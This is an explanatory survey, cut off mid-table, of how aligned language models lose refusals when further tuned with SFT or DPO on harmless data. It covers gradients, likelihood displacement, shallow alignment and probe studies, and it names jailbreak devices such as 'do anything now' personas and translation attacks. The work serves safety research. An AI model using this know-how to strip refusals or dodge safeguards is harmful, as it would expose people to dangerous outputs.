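# Safety drift when aligned models are further preference-tuned on benign data

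## Aligned models, preference tuning and what counts as safety drift

Safety drift is a loss of safe behaviour in a language model after further training for some other purpose. An aligned model is one that its developer has trained to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. Drift occurs when someone tunes such a model again on harmless material, perhaps to get better summaries or a friendlier tone, and it then answers requests that it used to refuse. Researchers documented this in 2023 for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate given responses. Much further tuning is instead preference tuning, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse responses. The evidence of drift from preference tuning is newer and more limited.

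### How a chat model learns to refuse

A pretrained language model continues text and has no settled habit of refusing requests. It learns to refuse in later training. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a typical recipe: supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of responses, then reinforcement learning. Safety examples make up a small part of the training data. In the SFT data for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, three safety collections supply about 90,000 of 2.27 million prompts, or 4%.

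The preference stage also includes safety data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reused the Olmo recipe, lists 10,957 of about 2.1 million SFT examples and 2,203 of about 150,000 preference pairs as coming from CoCoNot, a collection of requests that a model should decline. A CoCoNot pair is a safety pair if the prompt is harmful and the chosen response is the safer one.

The institute released the model at each stage, so outsiders can see when it starts to refuse. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) gave the non-reasoning 7B model harmful prompts from two test sets and had another language model judge whether each answer gave real help.

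| Stage of Olmo 3 7B Instruct | Unsafe answers, SORRY-Bench (436 prompts) | Unsafe answers, AILuminate (1,200 prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| After SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| After DPO | 5.3% | 8.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 3.9% | 9.8% |

Nearly all of the safety improvement came from SFT, and the DPO stage reversed a little of it. After DPO, the model gave about ten more unsafe answers on SORRY-Bench, which is too small a difference to support much of a conclusion. On AILuminate it gave about fifty more, rising from roughly 58 to 107. Refusals therefore weakened during preference tuning in a developer's own pipeline, even though the preference mix contained safety examples. Because it contained them, this result doesn't test the effect of harmless data alone.

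### Why anyone trains an aligned model again

Companies tune general chat models to fit their own products. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) reports that by January 2024, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon all let customers tune their models or had announced plans to. In the documentation for its tuning service, which it is now winding down, OpenAI recommends DPO for summaries that focus on the right things and for chat messages with the right tone and style. Model developers also use DPO to make a model more helpful in general.

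Preference tuning trains a model on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two responses, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. The documentation gives a helpfulness pair in which the prompt asks how cold San Francisco is today. The chosen response describes morning cloud and gives the day's high and low, while the rejected one says only that it is not particularly cold. In a hypothetical domain pair, the prompt might ask for a database query that returns each customer's latest order. The chosen query does so, while the rejected one returns the single latest order in the whole table. In a hypothetical style pair, the prompt might ask for an apology for a late parcel. The chosen response is two warm, plain sentences, and the rejected one gives the same facts in stiff, bureaucratic language.

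All of these are benign data, meaning training data with no harmful requests, answers or purpose. In a preference pair, this condition applies to both the chosen and the rejected response, and experiments do not always meet it. Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, tuned models on mathematics, engineering, law and cybersecurity questions, but they included unsafe responses among the rejected ones for DPO. Their DPO runs therefore trained the models against unsafe responses, which a customer's tone-of-voice data would not do.

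### What DPO rewards

The older route to learning from preferences, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has two steps. Developers fit a separate reward model to people's comparisons, then train the chat model to score well on it, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a single loss, computed directly on the pairs, can pursue the same objective:

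$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Bigl[-\log \sigma\bigl(\beta\,[\log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l)]\bigr)\Bigr], \qquad \rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)
$$

- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}$ is the loss, the number that training tries to make small.
- $x$ is a prompt, $y_w$ the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one (the letters stand for "win" and "lose").
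- $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ takes the average over it.
- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with weights $\theta$, assigns to response $y$ after prompt $x$.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the same probability under the reference model, a frozen model that is usually a copy of the starting point.
- $\rho(y)$ (rho) is the ratio of the two probabilities.
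- $\beta$ (beta) is a positive setting that controls how far the model may move from the reference model.
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm.

The ratio measures how much more or less likely a response is under the model being trained than under the reference model. The loss falls as the ratio for the chosen response rises relative to the ratio for the rejected one. At the first step the two models are identical, so the ratio is 1 for both responses and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.693. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) describes 0.1 as the usual default for beta. At that value, if training doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, the loss on that pair drops to about 0.626. With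 beta at 0.05, the same loss requires the chosen response to become four times as likely and the rejected one a quarter as likely. A lower beta therefore allows, and in effect encourages, larger changes from the reference model.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two responses, so it can fall even while the chosen response becomes less likely, provided that the rejected one's probability falls by a larger factor. Every term, including the comparison with the reference model, is computed on prompts in $\mathcal{D}$. If the pairs are about weather, databases and late parcels, the loss does not measure how the model would now respond to a request for malware. Any change in that behavior is a side effect of updating weights that the model uses for both kinds of prompt.

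SFT has a simpler loss, $-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})$, where $y_t$ is the next word or word-piece of a given response and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. Training raises the probability of that response without a rejected alternative or, in the plain version, a reference model. The two methods are often used together. OpenAI, for example, advises customers to run SFT on their preferred responses first and DPO afterwards. When both are used, safety drift in the finished model could come from either round.

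Either loss can be used to update all of the model's weights, as in full fine-tuning, or to train a smaller set of parameters. *LoRA* (2021) introduced a method that freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to each layer. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, this cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000. The model's refusals can still change, because the added matrices affect what it writes.

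### Counting unsafe answers and needless refusals

Safety is usually measured by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. A lower ASR means a safer model. The "attack" may be just a bluntly worded question. Judges differ widely in what they count as answering. Latif and colleagues scored the DPO version of Olmo 3 Instruct at 5.3% on SORRY-Bench with their own judge, and at 24.9% with the benchmark's judge model. A single ASR figure therefore means little, and it is more useful to compare ASR before and after preference tuning, using the same prompts and the same judge.

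Even that comparison can mislead. *Lost in Refusal* (Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham, 2026) applied SFT with LoRA to Tiny Aya Global, a 3.35-billion-parameter multilingual chat model that already refused most harmful requests. The training data was 1,800 harmless instructions in English, Korean and Chinese, screened to remove refusals and anything suspect. On direct harmful requests in Korean, the share of answers that an automatic safety classifier flagged rose from 5.2% to 17.9%, with no detected change in English. Three native Korean speakers from outside the team, who did not know which answers came from the tuned model, also found a rise, but one about 40% to 75% as large as the classifier's. The classifier also flagged answers to harmless Korean questions more often after tuning, by 5.5 percentage points, apparently in part because the model's writing had changed. Results from one model family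 and one classifier don't show how common this is, but they are a reason to trust the direction of an automatically scored change more than its exact size.

ASR also differs from one minus the refusal rate, because a model can deflect, warn, or answer a harmless version of the question without refusing. Before tuning, the same model refused 59.8% of the harmful Korean prompts, and the classifier flagged only 5.2% of its answers as unsafe, so at least a third of the answers were neither refusals nor flagged. In English, the refusal rate fell by 5.3 percentage points after tuning, but the flagged share did not detectably change.

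A model that refused everything would have an ASR of zero but be useless, so evaluations also need to measure over-refusal. This means refusing harmless requests, often because they resemble harmful ones, as when someone asks how to kill a frozen computer process. *XSTest* (2023) was an early test for this, a small hand-written set of safe prompts that a model should answer. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026), a software library for measuring and repairing safety drift, scores over-refusal separately for the same reason. Its main score averages refusal rates on harmful prompts over seven benchmarks and leaves out refusals of harmless but alarming-sounding ones. A fall in over-refusal after helpfulness tuning is an improvement, and only the loss of warranted refusals or other safe behaviour counts as drift.

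### Plain requests, jailbreaks and actions

Studies of safety after tuning measure different behaviours under similar names. The most basic is whether the model answers an undisguised harmful request. The Korean result above and most of the early findings concern this behaviour.

Jailbreak prompts test resistance to manipulation by wrapping the request in a device meant to defeat the refusal. Vennemeyer and colleagues used five such devices, including role-play, a persona instructed to "do anything now", and translation into Zulu. They also report an ASR for these prompts. A tuned model might still refuse the plain question but comply with the Zulu version, so a higher ASR on jailbreaks does not by itself show that ordinary refusals have weakened.

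Agents, models that carry out tasks using software tools, may act dangerously even when the request is legitimate. Plaut gives the example of a user with a nearly full disk who asks an agent to free as much space as possible, which the agent should do without deleting important files. In another task, the user wants a crew sent to a fire, and refusing could be among the least safe responses. All 19 open-weight models that Plaut tested on such tasks scored poorly on safety, typically acting at the first opportunity when they should have gathered information. The four that Plaut went on to tune had all been through their developers' safety training. Evidence about refusals in chat therefore cannot replace evidence about whether agents keep or lose careful habits, or vice versa.

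### How the problem came to light

This line of research began with a finding about SFT and plain requests. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tuned two safety-trained models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, for a single pass on popular instruction datasets. Alpaca and Dolly consist of everyday tasks with answers, and LLaVA-Instruct adds images. The team chose all three as ordinary, utility-oriented data with no safety examples mixed in. They changed all of Llama's weights, following Meta's recommended settings, and used OpenAI's tuning service for GPT-3.5.

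They then gave the models 330 harmful instructions, 30 in each of 11 categories that the two companies' usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 graded every answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The "harmfulness rate" is the share of answers that received a 5, the worst grade, so it is a strict version of ASR.

| Model | SFT data | Harmfulness rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
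| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The same model's starting rates differ slightly between datasets because each dataset came with its own system prompt, the instruction placed before a conversation. The team kept each prompt the same before and after tuning, so it can't have caused the rise. Most answers still didn't receive the worst grade, but the increases are large and appear in every row.

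Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally increased the damage to safety, but more passes over the data did not reliably do so. Models were consistently less safe on malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than in other categories. Qi and colleagues offered two possible causes without deciding between them. The model may forget its earlier safety training as new training overwrites it, or helpfulness and harmlessness may conflict, so that training for one erodes the other. They also predicted that some harmless datasets would do more damage than others, and later researchers searched for the worst examples.

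Both models are several generations old, but the effect persists. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) started with aligned models that answered none of the harmful test requests. After full fine-tuning on just 100 harmless examples, the attack success rate (ASR) exceeded 52% in every alignment condition, even when the examples were selected to conflict as little as possible with safety.

Researchers began studying the safety effects of preference tuning later than those of SFT, and have studied them far less. In January 2026, Vennemeyer and colleagues still described direct analysis of how the training objective affects safety as limited. Results from SFT cannot be assumed to hold for DPO, because DPO makes some responses less likely as well as others more likely, and it measures both changes against the aligned model it started from. The same harmless subject matter could therefore weaken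 refusals more or less under DPO than under SFT.

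## How training on harmless preference pairs can weaken refusals

Training on harmless pairs can weaken refusals as a side effect because it changes weights that the model also uses for harmful prompts. The DPO gradient shows how this happens. Experiments since 2024 have described more specifically what changes inside the model, but most of them used SFT rather than preference tuning for the later training.

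### The DPO gradient, term by term

Training lowers the loss by moving the weights in small steps against the gradient, the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each weight. For a single pair, define the scaled margin $u$ as

$$
u = \beta\,[\log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l)].
$$

The loss on that pair is $-\log\sigma(u)$, and its derivative with respect to $u$ is $-\sigma(-u)$. The chain rule then requires the gradient of $u$ itself. Because the reference model is frozen, its probabilities are constants and drop out. A step of size $\eta$ therefore changes the weights by

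$$
\Delta\theta = \eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-u)\,\bigl[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\bigr].
$$

The first gradient in the brackets raises the likelihood of the chosen response, and the second, which is subtracted, lowers the likelihood of the rejected response. SFT only raises the likelihood of its target responses.

The factor $\sigma(-u)$ scales the whole update. It is 0.5 at the start of training, when the margin is zero, and shrinks as the margin grows, to 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.02 at a margin of 4, so pairs that the model already separates widely contribute little. Pairs that it ranks in the wrong order get a weight above 0.5. Rafailov and colleagues tried training without this weight, raising the log-probability of chosen responses and lowering that of rejected ones. On summarization prompts, the resulting model produced little except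 the word "when", repeated. Log-probabilities have no lower bound, so the downward push would continue indefinitely if the shrinking weight did not restrain it.

### A brand-voice pair, worked through

Suppose a shoe retailer uses preference pairs to train its assistant to sound warmer. In one pair, a customer asks whether they can return some boots. The chosen response is "Of course! Pop them in the post within 30 days and we'll refund you in full." The rejected response is "Returns are accepted within 30 days for a full refund." Both responses are harmless and have the same content.

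The table shows this pair over the course of training at two values of beta. The log-ratio gap is the bracketed quantity in the definition of $u$, before beta scales it.

| Log-ratio gap | Scaled margin, loss and weight at beta 0.1 | Scaled margin, loss and weight at beta 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0.693, 0.50 | 0, 0.693, 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.4, 0.513, 0.40 | 2, 0.127, 0.12 |
| 20 | 2, 0.127, 0.12 | 10, 0.00005, 0.00005 |

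To bring the loss down from 0.693 to 0.127, the scaled margin must reach 2. At beta 0.5 that takes a gap of 4, meaning the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one have risen about 55-fold since training began. At beta 0.1 it takes a gap of 20, and the odds rise by a factor of about 485 million. A gap this large can come from small changes in probability, because it adds up over every token (a word or word-piece) in both responses. If each response were 200 tokens long, a gap of 20 would require the average chosen token to become about 5% more likely and the average rejected token about 5% less likely. In a pair as short as this one, the probability of each token has to change much more.

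Rafailov and colleagues used a beta of 0.5 for summarization instead of the usual 0.1, so both columns describe realistic settings. Beta also multiplies the step, which makes the first updates at 0.5 nominally five times larger. But many optimizers, including the one they used, rescale gradients, which cancels much of this difference. The remaining difference is how soon a pair's weight fades. At beta 0.1, a pair with a gap of 4 still has four-fifths of its original weight and keeps changing the model.

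### What the loss leaves unprotected

The DPO loss is computed only on the prompts in the dataset. Two models that assign the same probabilities to the retailer's responses therefore have the same loss, even if one refuses to write malware and the other writes it on request.

The older reinforcement learning method also doesn't directly limit drift on prompts outside the training data, since it averages its penalty for leaving the reference model over training prompts. But its penalty applies to responses the model itself generates, whereas DPO checks only the two responses in each pair. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) gives counterexamples in which a model satisfies DPO's objective well on the data but can stray without limit from the reference model on responses the data do not cover. DPO also doesn't directly limit drift on harmful prompts missing from the data. A higher beta restrains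 drift on the training prompts, but it protects refusals only to the extent that smaller changes there mean smaller changes elsewhere.

In practice, the only thing protecting refusals is that training starts from the aligned weights and takes a limited number of small steps. How much refusals change depends on how much training on harmless prompts also changes the model's responses to harmful ones.

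### A toy model of the side effect

A model with two features is enough to show this carry-over. Let it make a single decision, whether to open with warm assent ("Of course!") or in a reserved way, which for a harmful request means a refusal. The log-odds of assent are

$$
z(x) = w_1 f_1(x) + w_2 f_2(x),
$$

where $f_1$ is 1 for any request for help and $f_2$ is 1 only if the request is harmful. Set the aligned weights to $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = -5$. A harmless request then has log-odds of 1, so the model assents warmly 73% of the time. A harmful request has log-odds of $1 - 5 = -4$, and the model assents 1.8% of the time.

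We now tune the model with DPO on the retailer's pairs. On harmless prompts $f_2$ is zero, so the gradient changes only $w_1$, and the log-ratio gap equals the increase in $w_1$. At beta 0.5, the loss reaches 0.127 when the gap is 4 and $w_1$ is 5. The log-odds for a harmful request are then $5 - 5 = 0$, so the model assents half the time. At beta 0.1, reaching the same loss takes a gap of 20, and the model assents to almost every harmful request. The weight on harmfulness is still $-5$ in both cases, so the model has kept what it learned about harmful requests. Its general tendency to assent has grown enough to cancel that weight at beta 0.5 and outweigh it at beta 0.1.

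If harmful requests activate the shared feature at only half strength, with $w_2$ adjusted so that they still start at log-odds of $-4$, the gap of 4 raises assent to 12% instead of 50%. With no sharing, assent stays at 1.8%. If the retailer instead prefers the reserved voice, the same training with full sharing lowers the harmful log-odds to $-8$ and makes refusals firmer. Harmless data can therefore weaken or strengthen refusals, depending on which features the pairs reward and how strongly harmful prompts activate them.

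The general version of this calculation comes from research on learning dynamics, which studies how training on one example changes a model's predictions on others. Ren and Sutherland (2024) applied this research to language models in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses a formula from their work for the first token of a response. After one small training step on prompt $x$, the change in log-probabilities at another prompt $x'$ is approximately a product of three factors. One factor, the kernel, measures how much the outputs at $x$ and $x'$ respond to the same weights. In the toy model, the kernel equals the sharing strength, which is 1, 0.5 or 0 in the cases above. A real model has billions of weights and no labelled feature for "request for help", so researchers have to estimate the overlap. The toy model also puts the whole gap on one decision,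 while in a real pair the gap is spread over the full response.

### When the chosen response becomes less likely too

The DPO loss can fall while the chosen responses become less likely on average. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. The lost probability must go to some other response, and they call the displacement catastrophic if that response is much worse than the chosen one, for instance opposite in meaning.

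The simplest experiment used a single prompt, a statement with which the model had to agree or disagree in one token. Three pretrained models, OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B, each went through a round of SFT on the preferred answers and then DPO on that prompt. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained the most probability. Llama-3-8B, trained to prefer "Sure" over "Yes", shifted probability towards "Maybe", "No" and "Never".

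An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A language model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of its internal state and a vector for that token. If the token vectors stay fixed, a DPO step moves the state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected one's. Suppose the vectors have two coordinates, one for agreement and one for casual tone, with "No" at $(-2, 1)$, "Never" at $(-3, 0)$ and "Yes" at $(2, 1)$. If "No" is chosen over "Never", the step is in the direction $(1, 1)$. The subtraction cancels what the two negative answers have in common, and the remainder happens to point towards agreement. For each unit of movement, the score of "Never" falls by 3, the score of "No" falls by 1 and the score of "Yes" rises by 3. The gap between "No" and "Never" widens, which lowers the loss, but "Yes" gains the most.

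For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the model's internal states. If $s_w$ is the sum of those states over the chosen response and $s_l$ is the sum over the rejected one, the score is $\langle s_w, s_l\rangle - \lVert s_w\rVert^2$, and a high value predicts displacement. They tested it on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, by training the same three models with DPO on groups of 512 pairs with different scores. In every model, the probability of chosen responses fell more for groups with higher scores. For the groups with the lowest scores, it rose. Ordinary preference data can therefore cause displacement, but it doesn't always do so.

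Similarity in wording did not predict displacement in these tests, so the retailer can't assume that brand-voice pairs are especially prone to it just because the two responses say the same thing. It would have to compute the score with its own model. Displacement can also be harmless, since the customer will hardly notice if "Of course!" loses probability to "Sure thing!". Razin and colleagues infer from DPO's success in general instruction-following that this may often be the case there.

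"Unintentional Unalignment: Likelihood Displacement in Direct Preference Optimization" found that preference training meant to make models safer can reduce refusals. The study used Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which were already moderately aligned. Each model generated two answers per unsafe prompt from SORRY-Bench. A refusal counted as better than a non-refusal, and a separate reward model broke ties. For over 70% of prompts, both answers were refusals, so most pairs trained the model to prefer one refusal over another. DPO on these pairs reduced Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. When training used only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores, refusal rates no longer dropped.

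That experiment shows that DPO can weaken refusals even when they are the preferred responses, so a falling loss is poor evidence of safety. But every prompt in it was unsafe, so it does not show that benign data causes drift. For displacement from harmless pairs to weaken refusals, the shift in probability would have to carry over through shared weights from questions about boots to harmful requests. The UltraFeedback runs did not test this because they measured only the probability of chosen responses.

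*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* ties displacement to the length of training. It describes a "squeezing effect", in which running DPO for too long makes even the desired outputs less likely. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* attributes the effect to the updates that make rejected responses less likely. SFT has no such updates, so DPO could cause drift in this way even where SFT on the same chosen responses would be safe.

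### Refusals that depend on the first few words

A second explanation is that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a response. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue this in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* and call it shallow alignment. When they gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 330 harmful instructions, 96.1% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Once an answer starts that way, ordinary language patterns make a refusal the natural continuation.

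Researchers tested this by supplying the opening words of the model's answers. Without them, the pretrained Llama-2-7B, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When each answer had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. The researchers also compared the aligned and pretrained models on a fixed set of harmful answers. At each token, they measured how much the models' predictions differed, using Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The difference was concentrated in the first few tokens. Later in a harmful answer, the two models made similar predictions, so the aligned model had little to stop it from continuing a harmful answer once it had started one.

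Harmless SFT data can disturb the opening words of refusals. Llama-2-7B-Chat had a strong habit of starting ordinary answers with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but the answers in many task datasets start directly with the content. Correcting this habit produced unusually large gradients on the first tokens. The harmfulness rate rose from 1.5% to 13.6% after only ten steps of full fine-tuning on a dataset of database queries, and to 22.1% after ten steps on Samsum, a dataset of dialogue summaries. Most of the increase had happened by then, since the rates were 14.9% and 25.5% after more than 600 steps. The team hypothesized that these early updates also affect the opening words of refusals.

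A follow-up experiment used a training loss meant to protect the openings of responses. It penalized movement away from the aligned model heavily on the first five tokens and only lightly after that. The experiment also used a warmup, in which the learning rate rises gradually over the first ten steps. Separate runs show how much the loss and the warmup each contributed.

| SFT method, Llama-2-7B-Chat | Harmfulness rate after Samsum | Harmfulness rate after database queries |
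|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.4% | 15.4% |
| Standard, with warmup | 3.8% | 3.3% |
| Protected openings, no warmup | 23.1% | 2.0% |
| Protected openings, with warmup | 3.2% | 3.2% |

On harmless data, warmup alone provided almost all of the protection. Protecting the first few tokens of responses without warmup worked for the database queries but had no effect for the summaries. These results fit an explanation based on the first few training steps better than one based on the first few tokens. The second model in the study, Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, trained at a lower learning rate, barely drifted on any of the harmless datasets.

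Another experiment supports the shallow account more directly. Qi, Panda and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-Chat extra training on answers that begin harmfully and then switch to a refusal, along with ordinary instructions to keep it useful. After standard SFT on Samsum without warmup, this model had a harmfulness rate of 2.1%, compared with 23.4% for the original model after the same SFT. However, the extra training may have helped partly by adding more safety data, not only by making refusals deeper.

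All of these experiments used SFT, and DPO treats openings differently. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so when the chosen and rejected responses begin with the same words, the gradients for those words cancel exactly. Such a pair can affect the opening only indirectly, through shared weights. The boots pair affects it directly because one response starts with "Of course" and the other with "Returns". If shallow alignment were the main cause of drift under DPO, pairs with identical openings should weaken refusals less than pairs like this one.

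How shallow a model's refusals are also depends on its safety training, and the Llama-2 results are now dated. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly safety training suppressed the tokens of unsafe answers at each position. Between positions 20 and 100, average suppression across three models was 3.3 with standard DPO on safety data and 9.0 with a staged version of the training. Standard DPO therefore had an effect beyond the opening of an answer, but a much weaker one than staged training. Neither figure measures how well the refusals would survive later tuning on harmless data.

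### When the model stops acting on signs of harm

*When Safety Routing Breaks* argues that pretraining gives a model internal representations of harmful content, and that alignment then adds a route from those representations to a refusal. On this account, harmless tuning damages the route near the model's output but leaves the representations in place. The team that first reported drift in 2023 had suggested instead that tuning might make a model forget its safety training.

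The researchers further aligned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with safety data, then in most runs applied full SFT to examples from Alpaca. The first evidence comes from the sharpness of refusals, which is how strongly their probability reacts to small changes in the weights. After SFT on 100 examples, sharpness in part of the last layer rose 11.2-fold for refusals, but only 1.2-fold for correct answers to science questions. Some of this rise comes from how sharpness is measured. The gradient of a refusal's log-probability is close to zero when the model is nearly certain to refuse, and it grows when refusal becomes less likely, whatever the cause.

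The researchers also copied internal states from the aligned model into the tuned one just before it answered the same harmful prompt. Copying the last layer's state restored 96.9% of the aligned model's preference for refusal words over compliant ones. The last layer's state almost completely determines the next word, so a high figure is nearly guaranteed there and doesn't establish that the fault began in that layer. The effect grew gradually with the depth of the copied layer.

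The small amount of training needed to restore safety is more informative. After SFT on 100 harmless examples, further training on 10 safety examples brought the ASR back to 0%, and 50 were enough after SFT on 5,000. So few examples could hardly teach a model from scratch what counts as harmful. The researchers also made the tuned Llama models begin their answers with a refusal phrase. In the model with the most safety training, this cut the ASR from 59.6% to 2.1% without changing any weights. This is weaker evidence for the account, because Qi, Panda and colleagues got much the same effect from a model with no safety training.

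The paper also tested whether a model aligned with DPO would better retain its refusals. After two passes of DPO on safety preference data, with beta at 0.1, Llama 3.1 had an attack success rate (ASR) of 0%. The ASR rose to 66.96% after SFT on 100 Alpaca examples and to 67.88% after SFT on 5,000. DPO alignment therefore gave no lasting protection against SFT, but the result doesn't show what a second round of DPO on harmless pairs would do.

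The SFT recipe was also harsh. In a comparable run on a model aligned with SFT, 100 Alpaca examples raised the ASR from 0% to 59.6% and cut the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 63.1% to 47.2%. With 5,000 examples, the MMLU score fell to 27.6%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. A customer would probably discard such a model. Training the same model with LoRA on 100 examples slightly raised its MMLU score and brought its ASR to 11.0%. With 5,000 examples, the ASR reached 31.2%.

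Cao, Lyu and colleagues tested the central claim about representations in a larger study, *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (November 2026). They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell harmful from harmless requests using the internal states of eight aligned models. They then applied the unchanged probes to 138 versions of those models after SFT on harmless data, mostly with LoRA. In 84 of the versions, compliance with harmful requests had risen by at least 10 percentage points.

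At the last token of the request, the probes separated harmful from harmless requests about as well as before in every version, even one that complied with 91.7% of the harmful ones. But at the last token before the answer begins, the versions with weakened refusals kept a median of 38% of the original separation, compared with 87% in the others. Across all versions, the more compliance had risen, the less separation remained at this token, with a rank correlation of $-0.87$. Information about harmfulness was still present when the model finished reading the request, so forgetting what counts as harmful doesn't explain these failures. Instead, that information had less influence on the state from which the answer starts.

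These findings support the first half of the routing account better than the second. The weakened and unweakened versions began to diverge between 30% and 69% of the way through the layers, so the damage is unlikely to be confined to the output side. The toy model above is probably also too simple. It moves harmless and harmful requests equally far towards assent, whereas Cao and colleagues found that only harmful requests drifted, towards the harmless side. The comparison is loose, because the probes measure signs of harm, not willingness to help. The probes were also somewhat less stable on requests from new sources, keeping a median of 84% of the separation at the end of the request in the weakened versions. A probe can show that information is present but not that the model uses it, so the study could not establish that the later change caused the loss of refusals.

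### What has been tested under DPO on harmless pairs

| Explanation | Later training | Training data | Effect on refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood displacement, Razin and colleagues | DPO | Unsafe prompts, mostly with two refusals | Refusal rates fell |
| Likelihood displacement, Razin and colleagues | DPO | UltraFeedback, general preference pairs | Not measured |
| Shallow alignment, Qi, Panda and colleagues | SFT | Harmless summaries, database queries and mathematics | Harmful answers rose in Llama-2, barely in Gemma |
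| Safety routing, *When Safety Routing Breaks* | SFT | Harmless instructions | ASR rose sharply |
| Weakened signal before the answer, Cao and colleagues | SFT | Five harmless datasets | Compliance rose in 84 of 138 versions |

None of these studies tested its explanation by running DPO on an aligned model, with pairs in which both responses were harmless and helpful, and measuring refusals. *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026) came closest. It found that chosen responses stayed likely while refusals became less likely, but its rejected responses were refusals of harmless prompts. Plaut ran DPO for helpfulness on safety-trained agents, but measured their behaviour, not their internal changes.

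The side effect through shared weights is better supported, because it follows from the gradient and applies to any training method, but the gradient alone doesn't give its size or direction in a particular model. The probes that Cao and colleagues built could help settle whether DPO weakens refusals in the same way as SFT, since they need only one forward pass per request and no generated answers. Researchers could apply them to an aligned model, a copy tuned with DPO on brand-voice pairs, and another copy tuned with SFT on the chosen responses alone. Comparing the two tuned copies would also show how much the push away from rejected responses adds to any weakening.

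## What general chat and helpfulness preferences do to safety

General preference data is meant to improve a model's responses to ordinary requests. Training on most such datasets barely changes a chat model's overall safety score, but training on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing chatbots, has lowered it sharply. The main evidence comes from *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), in which Ivison, Wang and colleagues ran DPO on one model with 14 preference datasets. Their safety score is coarse, and the Arena votes were not strictly benign.

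### One model and 14 datasets

The starting model, TÜLU 2 13B, is a version of Meta's Llama 2 that had gone through SFT but no preference tuning. It already behaved like an aligned model, scoring 91.8 out of 100 on safety, compared with 32.7 for the pretrained Llama 2 and 91.9 for Llama 2 Chat, Meta's own aligned version. The team ran three passes of DPO on each dataset with beta at 0.01, a much looser constraint than the usual 0.1.

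| Preference dataset | Source | Pairs | Safety | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *None (starting model)* | | | *91.8* | *44.2* |
| HH-RLHF | Human raters | 158,530 | 93.1 | 45.4 |
| Nectar | Synthetic | 180,099 | 93.1 | 47.8 |
| StackExchange | Web votes | 500,000 | 92.6 | 44.6 |
| HelpSteer | Human raters | 9,270 | 92.5 | 45.2 |
| UltraFeedback, overall rating | Synthetic | 60,908 | 92.1 | 51.1 |
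| UltraFeedback, average of separate ratings | Synthetic | 60,908 | 91.9 | 52.8 |
| PRM800k | Human raters | 6,949 | 91.9 | 43.4 |
| Capybara | Synthetic | 7,563 | 91.5 | 46.1 |
| AlpacaFarm, human | Human raters | 9,686 | 90.7 | 44.5 |
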